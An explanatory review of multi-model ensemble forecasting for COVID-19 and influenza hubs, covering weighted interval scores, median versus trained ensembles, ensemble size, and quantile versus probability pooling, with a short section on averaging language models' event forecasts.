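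Each team forecasting deaths submitted 23 quantiles for each state and each of the next four weeks. A team's 90% quantile is the number that it thinks deaths have a 90% chance of not exceeding. At first, the hub averaged the teams' values at each quantile level. In late July 2020 it switched to the median, because a single team's software error could ruin the mean. Ray and colleagues found that the two methods scored about the same in most weeks, but that the mean occasionally failed badly.

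The hub's main measure is the weighted interval score (WIS), which combines the error of the median forecast with scores for ranges of different widths. Lower scores are better. The score for each range is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For example, if a team gives 40 to 60 deaths as its 50% range and 30 people die, the width adds 20. The outcome is 10 below the range, and the penalty for a 50% range is four times the miss, so the penalty adds 40 and the total is 60. The WIS is convex in each quantile, so the mean of the teams' quantiles cannot score worse than the teams do on average.

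### The ensemble against its members

Cramer and colleagues compared forecasts made over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. They adjusted each team's scores for how hard the weeks and places it covered were to forecast, and divided them by the score of a baseline that repeats the last reported number. The median model's row is calculated from their results for the 26 outside models.

| Forecast | Relative WIS | Relative error of point forecast | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
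|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 0.70 | 86% |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 0.72 | 0.76 | 82% |
| Median outside model | 0.89 | 0.87 | 78% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 2.74 | 87% |

The ensemble's lead over the two best models is too small to be strong evidence that it forecasts better. Errors in neighbouring weeks and states are correlated, which Cramer and colleagues say makes rigorous comparisons difficult. They write that the ensemble outperformed every model that contributed to it, but they scored only models that had submitted forecasts in at least 60% of the weeks. An average of 41 models submitted each week in 2021, so the comparison left out some contributors.

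The ensemble's advantage over the typical model is much clearer, and it matters more because nobody could have known in April 2020 which two models would be best. The ensemble was also the only forecast to beat the baseline in every location. Judging by its name, the lowest-ranked model was an ensemble too, so combining models did not guarantee accuracy.

The ensemble was rarely the best forecast for a particular state and week, and every other model came first more often. But only the ensemble ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. We should expect this from a median, because it lies in the middle of the forecasts, and at least one of them is usually closer to the outcome.

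### When most members err in the same direction

Cramer and colleagues examined several waves in which deaths rose and fell quickly. The models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Averaging cannot remove a bias that the members share, so the ensemble made the same errors. During these waves, fewer than 80% of outcomes in North Dakota and Florida fell inside the ensemble's 95% ranges. In Louisiana and Michigan, at least 95% did, but the ranges were very wide.

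The ensemble's worst four-week-ahead forecasts came in early December 2020, during the winter surge. Its average WIS was 111.7, compared with 70.1 for the baseline over the whole study, and 15 of the 26 other models did better that week. A median is never less accurate than most of its members when forecasting a single number, but it can be when scores are averaged across 50 states, because large errors in a few states can determine the result.

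Other ensembles have had the same trouble. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that coverage in the 2023–24 influenza season was lowest on December 30, when hospital admissions peaked. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that Australia's COVID-19 ensemble did worst during the first Omicron wave. This was the only period in which all four Australian teams contributed, so a larger ensemble did not prevent the failure.

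Choosing models by their performance at turning points alone would be a mistake. Cramer and colleagues warn that evaluating only those weeks could reward a model that predicts a sharp change every week. Such a model will look excellent in the few weeks when a sharp change happens and be wrong in most of the others.

### Giving more weight to teams with good records

Some teams did anticipate changes, so a hub might hope to learn which ones to trust. Ray and colleagues tested this with a "trained" ensemble of the ten teams with the best recent scores. If sₘ is team m's relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks, its weight is

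$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\theta s_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta s_j}}$$

Each week they chose the value of θ that would have worked best over those 12 weeks. When θ is 0, every team gets the same weight. When θ is 4, three teams with relative scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 get weights of 65%, 29% and 6%.

In Ray and colleagues' development data, trained ensembles beat equally weighted ones for both cases and deaths. The researchers then stopped changing their methods on May 3, 2021, and scored new forecasts until March 2022. In those forecasts, the trained ensembles still did better for deaths but did worse for cases.

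Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a good model can use rising cases to predict rising deaths. A few teams did this well throughout, and the trained median beat the plain median in nearly every week. Cases have no comparably reliable early signal. The teams with the best records on cases often just extended the recent trend, which fails when the trend changes.

The trained ensemble's weights went wrong during the Delta wave. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the hub that predicted the rapid rise in cases, and it had by far the best score. The ensemble then gave it more weight. But the model kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and within weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, one of the few models that predicted the Omicron rise.

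Ray and colleagues calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight and found that they were only weakly related from one week to the next. This differs from the usual explanation of the forecast combination puzzle, in which the best weights are stable but hard to estimate from a short record. A longer record would not help much if the models' ranking keeps changing. Ray and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on whether cases are rising or falling, though learning such a rule requires data from several waves.

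A simpler remedy was to limit the weight of any one team. A limit of 20% to 30% considerably improved the trained ensemble's forecasts of cases, mostly near the peaks. Ray and colleagues found this retrospectively, so it is weaker evidence than the test with fixed methods. The hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022, two months after it switched to trained weights for deaths.

In Europe, the same trained methods did worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so selecting the ten best models overall left some countries with very few forecasts to combine.

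### How many teams a hub needs

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, built every possible unweighted ensemble from five collections of US influenza and COVID-19 forecasts, each with 15 to 23 models. Every ensemble of at least four models beat the baseline, and Fox and colleagues recommend a minimum of four models for a forecast hub.

Adding models to an ensemble mostly made its accuracy more predictable. For influenza admissions, increasing the ensemble from four models to seven improved the average score by 2% but more than halved the spread of scores between ensembles. The correlation formula gives a similar gain in accuracy if the members' errors have a correlation of about 0.7. Part of the narrower spread is automatic, because larger ensembles drawn from the same pool share more members. For example, any two different sets of 20 models chosen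 from 21 have 19 models in common.

Europe's hub gave similar results. It collected forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries over a year, according to *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (November 2026) recombined the models for the five countries with the most submissions. They found that the largest improvements usually came as an ensemble grew from two to four members, and they advise hubs to collect about four to six models and take the plain median.

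The two studies appear to disagree about whether it helps to choose members by their past performance. Fox and colleagues found that the set of models with the best past score as an ensemble beat random sets of the same size 88% of the time. The set of models with the best individual scores did so 63% of the time. Becker and colleagues, who selected individual models by their last four weeks of scores, found no consistent benefit.

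The studies by Becker and colleagues and by Fox and colleagues used different benchmarks. Becker and colleagues compared against the ensemble of all available models, which is harder to beat than a random set. Fox and colleagues' best set of four models performed about as well as the published ensemble of all the models. Selection can therefore make a small ensemble nearly as good as a large one, but a hub that already has many forecasts gains little from discarding some.

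Becker and colleagues also found no clear advantage in mixing types of model, such as simulations of disease spread and purely statistical methods. They describe this as contrary to the ambiguity decomposition, but the decomposition implies a benefit from disagreement only when the members' average accuracy stays the same, and the more varied groups may have contained less accurate models. Few of the ensembles contained only one type of model, so a modest benefit from mixing could have gone undetected.

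### Influenza and COVID-19 seasons since the pandemic

CDC's influenza forecasting project, FluSight, has run most winters since 2013, and its ensemble was still in use in February 2026 (CDC, *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*). *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, June 2026) reports that the ensemble was among the top forecasts in all ten seasons studied, up to 2024–25, and that no one type of model was consistently best.

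The FluSight ensemble has usually not ranked first. It was second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. In 2024–25 its average weighted interval score was 140.8, about 9% worse than the 128.6 of the best model, PSI-PROF, according to the Carnegie Mellon Delphi Group's *season summary 2025*.

The top model changed from one season to the next. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* lists the top five models for two seasons, apparently in order. MOBS Gleam led in 2022–23, when the ensemble was fifth. A health department that chose MOBS Gleam on that basis would have had the fifth-best forecast in 2023–24, when the ensemble was second. Two seasons prove little, but forecast users do have to choose between last season's leader and the ensemble before they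 know which will do better.

Trained weights have had mixed results for influenza as well. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) applied Ray and colleagues' formula with the 30% limit to three seasons. The table gives the WIS relative to the plain median, so values below 1 mean the trained ensemble did better.

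| Method and weeks of past scores | National 2022–23 | National 2023–24 | National 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
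| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

Trained ensembles beat the plain median in 23 of the 36 comparisons. Training on two weeks of past scores improved state forecasts in all three seasons, whether the ensemble used a mean or a median. The state results are more reliable than the national ones, which come from a single series over 14 to 23 weeks per season. Still, Frutos and colleagues prefer the plain median for now, because no trained version did better throughout. Weighted means can also fail badly, as in 2022–23, when the trained means had errors more than twice the plain median's.

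England's health agency combines its own models instead of collecting forecasts from outside. In winter 2024–25, its influenza ensemble was on average 58% better than the individual models, but its COVID-19 ensemble was only 2% better (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*). The agency added and dropped models during the season, so the averages cover different weeks and both percentages are rough.

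### Averaging quantiles or averaging probabilities

A hub can combine probability forecasts in two ways, and the choice affects how uncertain the combined forecast is. Suppose one team expects 100 admissions and another expects 140, and both use a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Their 95% ranges are then about 80 to 120 and 120 to 160.

- Averaging quantiles takes the mean of the two teams' numbers at each probability level. The lower limits, 80.4 and 120.4, average 100.4, and the upper limits average 139.6. The combined range is therefore about 39 wide, the same as each team's.
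- Averaging probabilities, also called a linear pool, takes the mean of the two probabilities for each possible outcome. The pool's lower limit is the number with a 2.5% chance of a lower outcome. The second team gives almost no chance to anything below 100, so the first team's probability must be 5%, which puts the limit at 83.6. The upper limit is 156.4, and the range is about 73 wide.

Both combined forecasts have a mean of 120, but the quantile average gives a 38% chance of 115 to 125 admissions. The pool gives only a 6% chance, because neither team thought that range was likely.

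*Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* gives the variance of the pool. If forecast i has weight wᵢ, mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ is the combined mean, the variance is

$$\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\mu)^2$$

In the example, the pool's variance is 100 + 400 = 500, which gives a standard deviation of about 22. The second term measures how much the teams disagree about the mean. Quantile averaging leaves this term out, so its variance is never larger than the pool's.

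Bracher and colleagues note that the quantile average's narrower ranges are an advantage when the individual forecasts are well calibrated, but can be a disadvantage when those forecasts are overconfident. Most of the COVID-19 models were overconfident, with fewer than 95% of outcomes inside their 95% ranges, and the wider ranges of a pool would have corrected some of that.

But a pool is also more sensitive to outlying forecasts. Suppose nine teams expect 100 admissions and one expects 200, all with a standard deviation of 10. The outlier raises the pool's upper 95% limit to about 207, while the limit from the median of the teams' quantiles stays at about 120. The higher limit is a useful warning if the tenth team has correctly predicted a new wave, but a false alarm if its software has failed. Ray and colleagues point out that removing outliers beforehand is difficult, because sometimes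 only one or two models have predicted exponential growth correctly.

When all the teams miss a turning point in the same way, their forecasts agree and both methods give a range that is too narrow.

### Pooling language models' forecasts of events

Forecasters can also average the probabilities that several language models give for an event, such as whether a bill will pass by June. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens. Because the error is squared, a pool cannot score worse than the average of its members' scores, but it can score worse than the best member. The epidemic results do not show whether a pool would beat the best language model over many questions. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may overlap more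 than those of separate research teams.

A forecasting tournament also needs many questions to detect a difference between a pool and its member models. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and two equally good models each miss it by 10 percentage points, independently of each other. Each model has an expected Brier score of 0.260, and their average has 0.255. The gap is small because most of each score comes from chance in the outcomes, and it would take about 800 independent questions to reach twice its standard error. In a tournament with a hundred questions, either model could easily rank above the pool by luck.
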